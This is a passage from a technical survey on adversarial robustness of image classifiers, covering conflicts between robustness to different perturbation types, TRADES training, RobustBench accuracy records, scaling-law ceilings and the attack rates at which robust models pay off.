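The proof compares two attacked examples. The $L_\infty$ attacker takes an example of class $+1$ and subtracts $2\eta$ from each weak feature. The result has a strong feature typical of class $+1$ and weak features typical of class $-1$. The $L_1$ attacker takes an example of class $-1$ and reverses its strong feature, which gives the same mixture. No classifier can tell the two apart, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the classes swapped. Accuracies against these two attacks therefore add up to 1, and stronger attacks can only lower the total.

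With the numbers used earlier (a strong feature that is right 95% of the time, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$), a classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy against the $L_\infty$ attacker and 0% against the $L_1$ attacker. A classifier that averages the weak features has about 99.9% accuracy against the $L_1$ attacker, who can hardly move the average, and 0.1% against the $L_\infty$ attacker.

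This theorem still holds when the strong feature always matches the label, unlike the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. In that case, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to $L_\infty$ changes, but it can't also resist $L_1$ changes.

The result assumes only one strong feature. If there were a hundred, an $L_1$ attacker with the same budget could reverse only one of them, and a majority vote would withstand both attackers. Photographs may well contain many strong features, so the theorem shows that such conflicts are possible but does not show that they are severe in practice.

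Tramèr and Boneh also proved a version for rotations and shifts. They arrange the features in a grid and let the attacker move the strong feature to any of $N$ places (49 for shifts of up to three pixels). A classifier that uses the feature in the strong feature's usual place may get a weak one instead, while one that ignores all $N$ places has to rely on the remaining weak features, which an $L_\infty$ attacker can reverse. The average accuracy is again at most one half, plus a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

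### Training against several attacks at once

The obvious remedy is to train on every kind of attack. Tramèr and Boneh ran all the attacks on each training picture and trained on the version that raised the loss most. Training on all the attacked versions together gave similar results. With either method, the computation needed to make the examples grows with the number of attacks. The table gives their MNIST results. In the last column, the attacker may choose the most effective of the three kinds of change for each picture.

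| Attack used in training | Clean | $L_\infty$ 0.3 | $L_1$ 10 | $L_2$ 2 | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| $L_\infty$ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| $L_1$ | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| $L_2$ | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| Strongest of the three | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Robustness carries over fairly well between $L_1$ and $L_2$ changes, but not between either of them and $L_\infty$ changes. Training on all three kinds of change gave by far the best accuracy in the last column. If the three kinds of robustness didn't conflict at all, that accuracy could have been as high as 71.8%, the lowest of the three accuracies that networks reached when trained and tested on a single kind of change.

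Gradient masking causes part of the shortfall. The network trained on all three attacks learned the same threshold filters as the $L_\infty$ network, which hid the useful gradients from the $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks during training. So PGD is not always strong enough to train against, even though it had worked well for $L_\infty$ changes alone.

Training on both kinds of change reduced robustness less on CIFAR-10. A network trained on $L_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy against them but only 16.4% against $L_1$ changes of up to 2000/255, which is enough to change seven colour values completely. A network trained on the $L_1$ changes kept 66.2% against those and 53.4% against the $L_\infty$ changes. A network trained on whichever change was stronger for each picture kept 65.7% against the $L_\infty$ changes, 62.5% against the $L_1$ changes, and 61.1% when the attacker could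 choose between them. Its clean accuracy was 91.2%, between the 92.0% and 90.8% of the networks trained on one kind. Compared with training on one kind alone, training on both lowered robustness to that kind by about four or five points, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

The networks trained on several attacks reached 100% accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images, so they had enough capacity for both kinds of robustness on those images, but the robustness did not generalise to new ones. This fits the view that robust training lacks data, although Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised the training images because they learned no features robust to both attacks.

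An attacker can also mix the two kinds of change, for example by rotating a picture half as far and adding half as much noise. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on both rotations and $L_\infty$ noise had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. On MNIST, mixing reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ changes on CIFAR-10 made less difference, reducing accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh proved that mixing these two does not help an attacker against a linear classifier, and networks are close to linear near most pictures.

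### Thirty-two attacks on ImageNet

Testing only one size of each attack can mislead, because a defence may seem not to carry over when the second attack is just stronger. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, therefore used five types of attack at six or seven sizes each, 32 in all, on 100 ImageNet classes. Three types used the $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_1$ norms, a fourth limited the change to the numbers that JPEG stores for an image, and the fifth, elastic deformation, moved pixels as if stretching a rubber sheet. They trained networks against each type over the range of sizes and tested every network against all 32 attacks.

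Robustness to elastic deformation carried over poorly. Training against larger elastic deformations generally raised accuracy against large deformations of that kind but lowered it against all the other types of perturbation. This held over a range of sizes, so it can't be due to an unlucky choice of $\epsilon$. The elastic attack was also the hardest to optimise, and Kang and colleagues weren't sure that even 100 steps found the worst deformation.

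Training against $L_2$ changes was a better general defence than training against the more popular $L_\infty$ changes. It gave slightly lower accuracy against $L_\infty$ attacks but higher accuracy against the other four types. A defender who doesn't know which of these five types to expect may therefore do better with $L_2$ training.

Kang and colleagues suggest that the smallest perturbation size should be mild enough that training against it barely lowers clean accuracy, and that the largest should either confuse people or greatly reduce the accuracy of adversarially trained networks.

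### Networks that ignore changes they should notice

A network that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust to small changes but useless as a classifier. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, argue that robust training pushes real networks somewhat in this direction. They looked for small changes that alter the correct label but not the network's answer, a failure they call excessive invariance.

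Robustness to one kind of change can fail to carry over to another. For example, rounding pixel values makes MNIST classifiers robust to $L_\infty$ changes, but two pictures that people read as different digits can become identical after rounding, so the classifier gives them the same label.

Jacobsen and colleagues made examples automatically. Starting from an MNIST digit, they searched for the most similar training digit of another class, allowing rotations, shifts and stretches, and copied over only the patches of pixels that mattered. The $L_0$ version changed about 26 pixels on average, and the $L_\infty$ version moved every pixel towards the other digit by at most 0.3.

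Forty people labelled the altered digits. Their most common answer differed from the original label for 55 of 100 digits altered by the $L_0$ method and for 21 of 100 altered by the $L_\infty$ method. When at least 70% of the people had to agree on the new label, the counts fell to 48 and 14.

The first comparison of networks was inconclusive. On the $L_0$ images that had changed class, an ordinary network agreed with people 54% of the time and a network built to resist $L_0$ changes only 38%, as the argument predicts. But a network trained to resist $L_\infty$ changes agreed 56% of the time. On the $L_\infty$ images, every network was wrong almost every time.

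The follow-up, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), found clearer evidence. It reports that the more robust a network was, the more often its labels differed from people's on such images. This was true even of networks robust only to $L_\infty$ changes below 0.1. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but the robust networks still classify it as a 3.

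They also altered digits by hand, which worked better than the automatic method. The table gives the share of digits that people then labeled differently.

| $L_\infty$ limit | Automatic | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

These figures undermine the usual MNIST test, which counts any departure from the original label as an error, even when the attacker has really changed the digit. Judging by this sample of 100 digits, a classifier that labelled every image as people do would have a robust accuracy of at most about 74% at the standard limit of 0.3. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 89.3%, so some of its measured robustness must come from keeping the original label on images that people would label differently.

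The problem is much worse at a limit of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to keep the original label for 87% of test digits under any change within that limit. A network that always agreed with people could do so for only about 12%. On the digits altered by hand, the tested network agreed with people 12% of the time, no better than chance. The proof was correct, but some of the images within the limit were pictures of other digits.

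A better distance measure would solve this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the original classification task. If a measure always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, anyone could classify perfectly by copying the label of the nearest labelled picture.

Nearly all the evidence comes from MNIST, where the usual limit on the size of a change is very large. For ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues show a goldfinch replaced by a pineapple with an $L_2$ change of 19. Changing every pixel value by the usual 4/255 gives an $L_2$ change of only about 8 at Inception's resolution. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same conflict to appear in photographs once someone can train networks that resist larger changes.

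### Blur, noise and weather

Photographs are also changed by things nobody designed, such as blur, camera noise, fog and snow. Researchers call these changes common corruptions and usually measure a network's average accuracy over them, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst change allowed. The two measures differed widely in the rotation experiments. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 60.9% accuracy after a random rotation and shift and 2.8% after the worst one. Training on random rotations and shifts raised accuracy to 90.9% for random changes but only to 58.9% for the worst ones.

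Ford and colleagues expected defences against adversarial examples to help with noisy pictures too, but the MNIST results of Schott and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the kind of noise. PGD training made almost no difference with Gaussian noise, which had to reach an $L_2$ length of about 5.2 to fool the ordinary network on a typical digit and 5.4 to fool the PGD-trained one. With salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, the ordinary network tolerated 44 changed pixels and the PGD-trained one only 13.5. This is likely because salt-and-pepper noise pushes pixels well past the threshold of the PGD-trained network's filters.

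A classifier's robustness can also vary from one natural corruption to another. Tramèr and Boneh cite two 2019 studies, one by Hendrycks and Dietterich and one by Geirhos and colleagues, in which no classifier did best on every corruption.

Pictures can also change in what they show. In the Waterbirds dataset, most training pictures of water birds have water in the background, so a network may learn to recognise the water. An earlier study found that adversarial training with $L_1$ or $L_2$ changes makes networks rely more on such misleading features. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) used a simplified model with Gaussian features and found that $L_\infty$ changes to the training data can instead reduce this reliance when the misleading feature is only moderately correlated with the label. When the correlation is very strong,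 the benefit remains only if the true feature is easier to learn. They tested this on synthetic data, so whether it holds for real photographs remains open.

### Attacks not seen in training

Since 2023, researchers have tested robustness to many attacks more systematically. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, a benchmark from that year that tests 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing, whose accuracy no attack can lower, even though their average performance across the attacks had improved. The worst case depends heavily on the strength of the strongest attacks, so this result doesn't mean the models fail against small changes of every type.

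Later models are still more robust to some kinds of change than others. In 2026 Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard against changes in several norms, rotations, and changes to a picture's content. Their worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points below their average. A leaderboard that ranks models by a single norm doesn't show this gap, and Talluri notes that new attacks can reverse its rankings.

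Some researchers no longer try to anticipate every attack and instead update the model when a new one appears. Fine-tuning on a new attack can make a network lose its robustness to older ones. A 2025 method called continual robust training reduces this effect with a penalty on the network's logits. Its developers tested it on more than 100 combinations of attacks, all drawn from a fixed list. The method gives no guarantee against a type of attack that the network has not yet trained on, and the model can be updated only after someone has noticed the new attack and collected examples of it.

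## How much clean accuracy robustness costs as data and models grow

Scores against one norm are a poor guide to performance against other attacks, but researchers have measured them in much the same way since 2017, so they are the best record of how much clean accuracy is lost in exchange for robustness. In 2017, PGD training lowered a CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by 7.9 points, and the network still failed on more than half of attacked pictures. By 2025, the best robust network had higher clean accuracy than the ordinary network of 2017 and failed on a quarter of attacked pictures. But ordinary networks had also improved, and on harder datasets robust networks still lose a lot of clean accuracy.

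### TRADES and the weight on robustness

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts. A classifier fails on an attacked picture either because it was already wrong about the original, or because the original lies so close to the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, that the attacker can push it across. Therefore

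$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error},$$

where the boundary error is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the boundary. It equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a clean error of 5.2% and a boundary error of 94.8%. For the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues the figures are 12.9% and 43.1%, so PGD training more than halved the boundary error and more than doubled the clean error.

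A small example shows how the two parts can conflict. Zhang and colleagues divide the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width $\epsilon$ with alternating labels. A classifier that learns the stripes has no clean error, but every point is within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every point the same label has 50% clean error and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%, the lowest possible. In this example, the attacker can change a point's correct label by moving it into the next stripe, whereas small changes to a photograph are assumed to leave its correct label unchanged.

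Counts of right and wrong answers have no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replace both errors with smooth upper bounds. Suppose the label $y$ is 1 or $-1$ and the sign of a score $f(x)$ gives the prediction. Their training method, TRADES, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big],$$

where $\phi(a)$ is a loss such as $\log_2(1+e^{-a})$, which is small when $a$ is large and positive. The product $f(x)f(x')$ is positive when the clean picture and the attacked one are on the same side of the boundary, so the term with the maximum pushes the boundary away from the pictures. For more than two classes, this term measures how much the predicted probabilities differ between the two pictures, and trainers multiply it by a weight $\beta$, which plays the part of $1/\lambda$.

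With $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary training. If $\beta$ is very large, the network minimises the loss by giving every image the same output. Adversarial logit pairing also penalised differences between a clean image and its attacked version, but TRADES searches for the attacked version that makes the difference largest. Zhang and colleagues proved that no tighter bound of this kind holds for all data and all classifiers. Their method follows the theorem only loosely, because they drop one function from the bound and use $\lambda$ to compensate.

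In tests with AutoAttack, the TRADES network has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy, compared with 87.14% and 44.04% for the PGD-trained network. Its clean accuracy is 2.2 points lower and its robust accuracy 9.0 points higher, at a marginally smaller $\epsilon$. An entry based on TRADES also won a 2018 competition for robust classifiers that had about 2,000 entries.

In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained one network on CIFAR-10 with five values of the weight $\beta$ and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255.

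| Value of $\beta$ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
| Robust accuracy | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

Raising $\beta$ from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points, as expected, but robust accuracy hardly changed and ended slightly lower. The difference between the two best robust scores is nine test images. The usual trade-off must return at some $\beta$ below 2, because ordinary training produces almost no robustness. The best $\beta$ also varies between networks, and an earlier team had found that 5 worked best for a convolutional network.

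Adversarial training may lose some clean accuracy unnecessarily. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the training images that a small network classified correctly but that a change of only 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. Weakening the training attack on these images alone raised clean accuracy and left robustness about the same, while weakening it on all the other images made the network much less robust.

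### The record on CIFAR-10

Croce and colleagues accept a classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard only if a standard attack can test it reliably. They exclude classifiers with zero gradients, random choices or an optimisation loop at test time, features that misled many testers in 2018. These rules exclude the randomized oscillator network of Habibi and colleagues, whose 76.63% result was already doubtful.

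In April 2026, a convolutional network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) had the highest robust accuracy on the leaderboard. The table shows progress up to that network and the 2025 transformer of Wu and colleagues. The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, except in the 2020 row, which uses a slightly stronger test.

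| Year | Network | Extra pictures | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | PGD training | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network, similar method | real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | Redesigned convolutional network | 50 million generated | 93.27% | 71.07% |
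| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Transformer, Wu and colleagues | 50 million generated | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The 2017 paper reported 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under PGD attack. AutoAttack lowers the second figure to 44.04%, so comparing the paper's PGD result with later AutoAttack results understates progress by less than two points. Between 2017 and 2025, clean error fell from 12.9% to 4.2% and boundary error from 43.1% to 20.8%. For a given network and dataset, a trainer often has to accept more of one error to reduce the other, but better data and longer training reduced both.

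In the early years, high clean accuracy in a supposedly robust network was often a sign that the defence did not work. One 2020 defence on the leaderboard has 93.79% clean accuracy but 0.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, and another has 91.03% clean accuracy and 0% under AutoAttack.

Even AutoAttack can overestimate the robust accuracy of top-ranked networks. MeanSparse, a 2024 add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's features, seemed to raise the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack that used BPDA to get past the add-on lowered it to 73.10%. According to RobustBench, the same approach lowered the accuracy with MeanSparse from 72.08% to 68.94% on the 2023 network and from 44.78% to 42.25% on a CIFAR-100 network. All three networks then scored lower than they had without MeanSparse.

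### What generated pictures and network design contribute

Wu and colleagues varied the share of diffusion-generated images in training while keeping the architecture and training length fixed. They tested the networks with 40 steps of PGD, which usually gives slightly higher robust accuracy than AutoAttack.

| Share of generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
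| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Replacing 90% of the real images with generated ones raised both clean and robust accuracy by about 17 points. A network trained only on generated images did almost as well as the best mixture.

This result supports the view that a shortage of data caused much of the conflict, but the generated pictures are not independent examples, which are what Schmidt's theorem concerns. The diffusion model was trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, so its output adds no new photographs, only the model's assumptions about how pictures vary. Part of the benefit probably comes from making it impossible for the network to memorise its training set.

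The table combines leaderboard entries with results from Wu and colleagues. Because different teams trained the networks, the effects of size, data and design are harder to separate. A WideResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and compares every patch with every other.

| Network | Generated pictures | Clean | Robust |
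|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 100 million, 2021 generator | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet, 36 million weights | 100 million, 2021 generator | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet, 267 million weights | 100 million, 2021 generator | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet, 267 million weights | 50 million, 2023 generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Transformer, 85 million weights | 50 million, 2023 generator | 94.35% | 71.31% |
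| Transformer, 302 million weights | 50 million, 2023 generator | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| The same, trained five times as long | 50 million, 2023 generator | 95.76% | 74.97% |

With the data fixed, replacing the smallest convolutional network with the largest added 7.6 points of robust accuracy but only 1.4 points of clean accuracy. A better image generator added about 4.5 points to both, even with half as many images. Replacing the large WideResNet with a transformer of similar size added 1.5 points to both. Training the transformer longer added 1.0 point of clean accuracy and 2.8 points of robust accuracy. Better images therefore reduced the loss of clean accuracy the most, and the choice of architecture had comparatively little effect.

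Wu and colleagues also changed the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the value of $\beta$ and other settings, so the 1.5 points may not all come from the architecture. The optimiser probably doesn't explain the difference, because training a WideResNet with the transformer's optimiser raised its robust accuracy only from 67.31% to 67.42%.

Transformers trained without generated images have no advantage in these results. The one that Wu and colleagues trained only on real images had 77.16% clean accuracy, well below the 84.92% of the 2019 TRADES network. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (October 2026) started from a transformer trained on ImageNet and adversarially trained it on CIFAR-10 for 40 passes through the data. It reached 85.04% clean accuracy and 43.60% under 20-step PGD, about the same as the 2017 results, though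 they used a single graphics card and wanted to save memory rather than set a record.

### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so each class has only 500. The best network on its leaderboard has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy at 8/255. The transformer of Wu and colleagues reached 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary networks get about 96% clean accuracy.

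Combining the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one can recover clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a combination called MixedNUTS has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy, 7.9 points higher and 0.9 points lower, respectively, than the best single network on the leaderboard. On CIFAR-10, it gained about two points of clean accuracy and lost one of robust accuracy. These results suggest that a robust network alone often loses more clean accuracy than its robustness requires.

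Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small design changes matter a good deal on ImageNet, where the usual $L_\infty$ limit is 4/255. The most important change was replacing the layer that first cuts an image into patches with a few convolutional layers. This improved robustness to $L_\infty$ perturbations, and improved it even more for $L_1$ and $L_2$ perturbations, which the networks had not been trained on.

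The most robust ImageNet model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is a transformer with the MeanSparse add-on. It has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, though a better attack would probably lower the robust figure. The average clean accuracy of new robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, while the best ordinary models reached 91.0% in 2022.

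### Comparison with ordinary networks

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy but not the score of a comparable ordinary network. Bunzel made that comparison in July 2026 for 186 robust models on RobustBench. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy for models with a published score for an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture. It also gives the average gap between the ten most robust models and the best ordinary model of any kind.

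| Dataset and limit | Exact matches | Loss against the same architecture | Top ten against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points | 5.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points | 21.2 points |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 13.1 points |

Bunzel also matched 94 models to a related architecture when no exact score existed. These comparisons are less reliable than the exact matches, and at least one is wrong. The stated loss of 20.21 points for the top CIFAR-100 model is the difference between its 75.13% and the 95.34% that an ordinary network scored on CIFAR-10.

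Even these averages don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, although Bunzel says they do. They mix models from 2018 with models from 2024, which makes today's loss of clean accuracy look too large. But many recent robust networks trained on millions of generated images, while their ordinary counterparts did not, which makes the loss look too small. One robust ImageNet model even scores 0.39 points higher than the ordinary model with the same architecture.

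The trend is clearer within a single architecture. A WideResNet with 36 million weights reaches about 96.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training. The robust version by Carmon and colleagues was 6.3 points below the ordinary network in 2019, and a 2023 version trained on 20 million generated pictures was 3.6 points below it. The gap has kept shrinking, as one would expect if much of it came from limited data. The remaining gap would be somewhat larger if the ordinary network were also trained on the generated pictures. Wu and colleagues report no score for their transformer after ordinary training, so its exact gap is unknown.

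### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far more data and larger networks can go. They trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality, and fitted the loss under attack with formulas such as

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The terms with $A$ and $B$ shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ stays the same. Lower-quality images make $B$ and $E$ larger, so a bad image generator both reduces the best performance that scaling can reach and slows progress toward it.

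The fits showed that the previous record network was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. With the same computation, a network with 79 million weights, trained on more images, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the old network, which had 267 million weights. Applying the same fits with more computation produced the 73.71% network.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with unlimited perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations. That is about a billion times the computation used for their own best network, and it would take 25,000 of the fastest graphics cards of the time 3,000 years. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, published in 2023, is another attempt to fit scaling laws.

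An extrapolation over nine powers of ten may be unreliable, although a second formula with a different shape gave similar results. The fitted constants also come from one family of networks, and another architecture or training method might follow a better curve. Wu and colleagues' transformer scored 1.3 points higher than the 73.71% network after training on as many images in total, even though fewer of them were distinct and the generator was slightly worse.

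To find out why accuracy on attacked images should have a ceiling below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images that fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled these images. Assuming that people and GPT-4 would also correctly label every attacked image the network got right, the people's average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46% and GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

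People failed on many of these pictures because the attack had changed what they show. The team judged 727 of them invalid because the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, for example because a horse had come to look like another animal. The rest had become too unclear to recognise. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

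Tramèr and colleagues had found the same flaw in the MNIST test and expected it to appear in photographs once networks became robust enough. The flaw also weakens the argument of Yang and colleagues that the CIFAR-10 classes are well separated. If a change of 8/255 can turn a picture of one class into what people see as another, the classes are closer together than the dataset's pictures suggest.

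The match between the predicted ceiling and the human score is weaker evidence of a limit than it looks. AutoAttack altered the pictures to fool one network, and attacking a different network would have produced different pictures and a different human score. Nobody searched for changes that fool people, so the 90% doesn't measure human robustness. It also comes from only three labellers, all from the same team. The invalid pictures are better evidence. A classifier that saw every picture exactly as people do would fail on most of them, so it would score at most about 93% on the usual test, and less if the attacker searched for more such pictures.

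These results count against the claim that today's architectures are inherently fragile. The robust accuracy of broadly similar convolutional networks rose from 44% to 74% through better data, larger size and longer training, and the predicted ceiling is no lower than estimated human performance. Some of the remaining errors are on invalid test pictures, but the 74% network still misclassifies about a fifth of the valid ones, and removing those errors by scaling alone would take an infeasible amount of compute. Fragility is therefore a lasting practical problem with current methods, even if the architecture doesn't make it inevitable. The evidence covers only $L_\infty$ changes to pictures 32 pixels wide, and the much lower scores on CIFAR-100 leave more room for doubt.

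### When a robust model is worth using

Whether to accept the loss of clean accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. Let $C$ be the clean accuracy that the robust model loses compared with an ordinary one, $R$ the robust accuracy that it gains, and $p$ the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. The robust model makes fewer errors overall if $pR$ is greater than $(1-p)C$, which means

$$p > \frac{C}{C+R}.$$

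Raghunathan and colleagues compare two CIFAR-10 networks. The ordinary one has 95.2% clean accuracy and 3.5% robust accuracy, while the PGD-trained one has 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy. PGD training thus lowers clean accuracy by 7.9 points and raises robust accuracy by 42.3 points, so the robust network is the better choice only if more than about 16% of inputs are attacked.

Goodfellow calculated a share of 7.1% for ImageNet in 2018, but he used the robust accuracy claimed for adversarial logit pairing, which soon proved far too high. The table shows the same calculation for later models, comparing them with the best ordinary models except in the 2023 row, where both networks have the same architecture. Every ordinary model after 2017 is assumed to fail on all attacked pictures.

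| Robust model | Clean loss | Robust gain | Share of attacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training, 2017 | 7.9 | 42.3 | 15.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, 2023 | 3.6 | 67.3 | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, transformer, 2025 | 3.7 | 75.0 | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-100, transformer, 2025 | 13.6 | 44.1 | 23.6% |
| ImageNet, most robust model | 12.2 | 62.1 | 16.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the share of inputs that must be attacks for the robust model to be the better choice has fallen to less than a third of its 2017 value. The 2025 transformer is better than the ordinary network of 2017 at any rate of attack, because its clean accuracy is also higher. On ImageNet, the required share is still 16.4% if the alternative is the best ordinary model, but only 5.8% if it is a typical one with 82.6% accuracy. Errors in the measured robustness have little effect on this result. If the ImageNet model's true robust accuracy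 were 55%, the share would rise only from 16.4% to 18.2%.

A combination of networks can be the best choice at some rates of attack. One on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard has 85.21% clean and 38.72% robust accuracy. Of the CIFAR-100 models discussed here, the best ordinary one makes the fewest errors when less than 22% of inputs are attacked, this combination makes the fewest between 22% and 34%, and the transformer makes the fewest above 34%. MixedNUTS is not the best at any rate of attack. Goodfellow had noticed the same about PGD training on ImageNet, which was worse than one of the two alternatives at every rate.

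These calculations follow Goodfellow in assuming that all errors are equally harmful. If an error under attack does $k$ times as much harm as an ordinary one, the required share becomes $C/(C+kR)$. With $k = 10$, it falls from 15.7% to 1.8% for the 2017 network and from 4.8% to 0.5% for the 2025 transformer. A robust model can therefore be worth using even when attacks are rare, if successful attacks do serious harm. Goodfellow also points out that attackers may prefer vulnerable models, so the ordinary model might face more attacks than the robust one.

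The gain $R$ is harder to justify for a real system because it assumes the attacker stays inside the norm ball. Suppose the attacker uses stickers or crops instead, and the robust network gains only 5 points against them. The 2025 transformer would then be worth using only if at least 43% of inputs were attacks.
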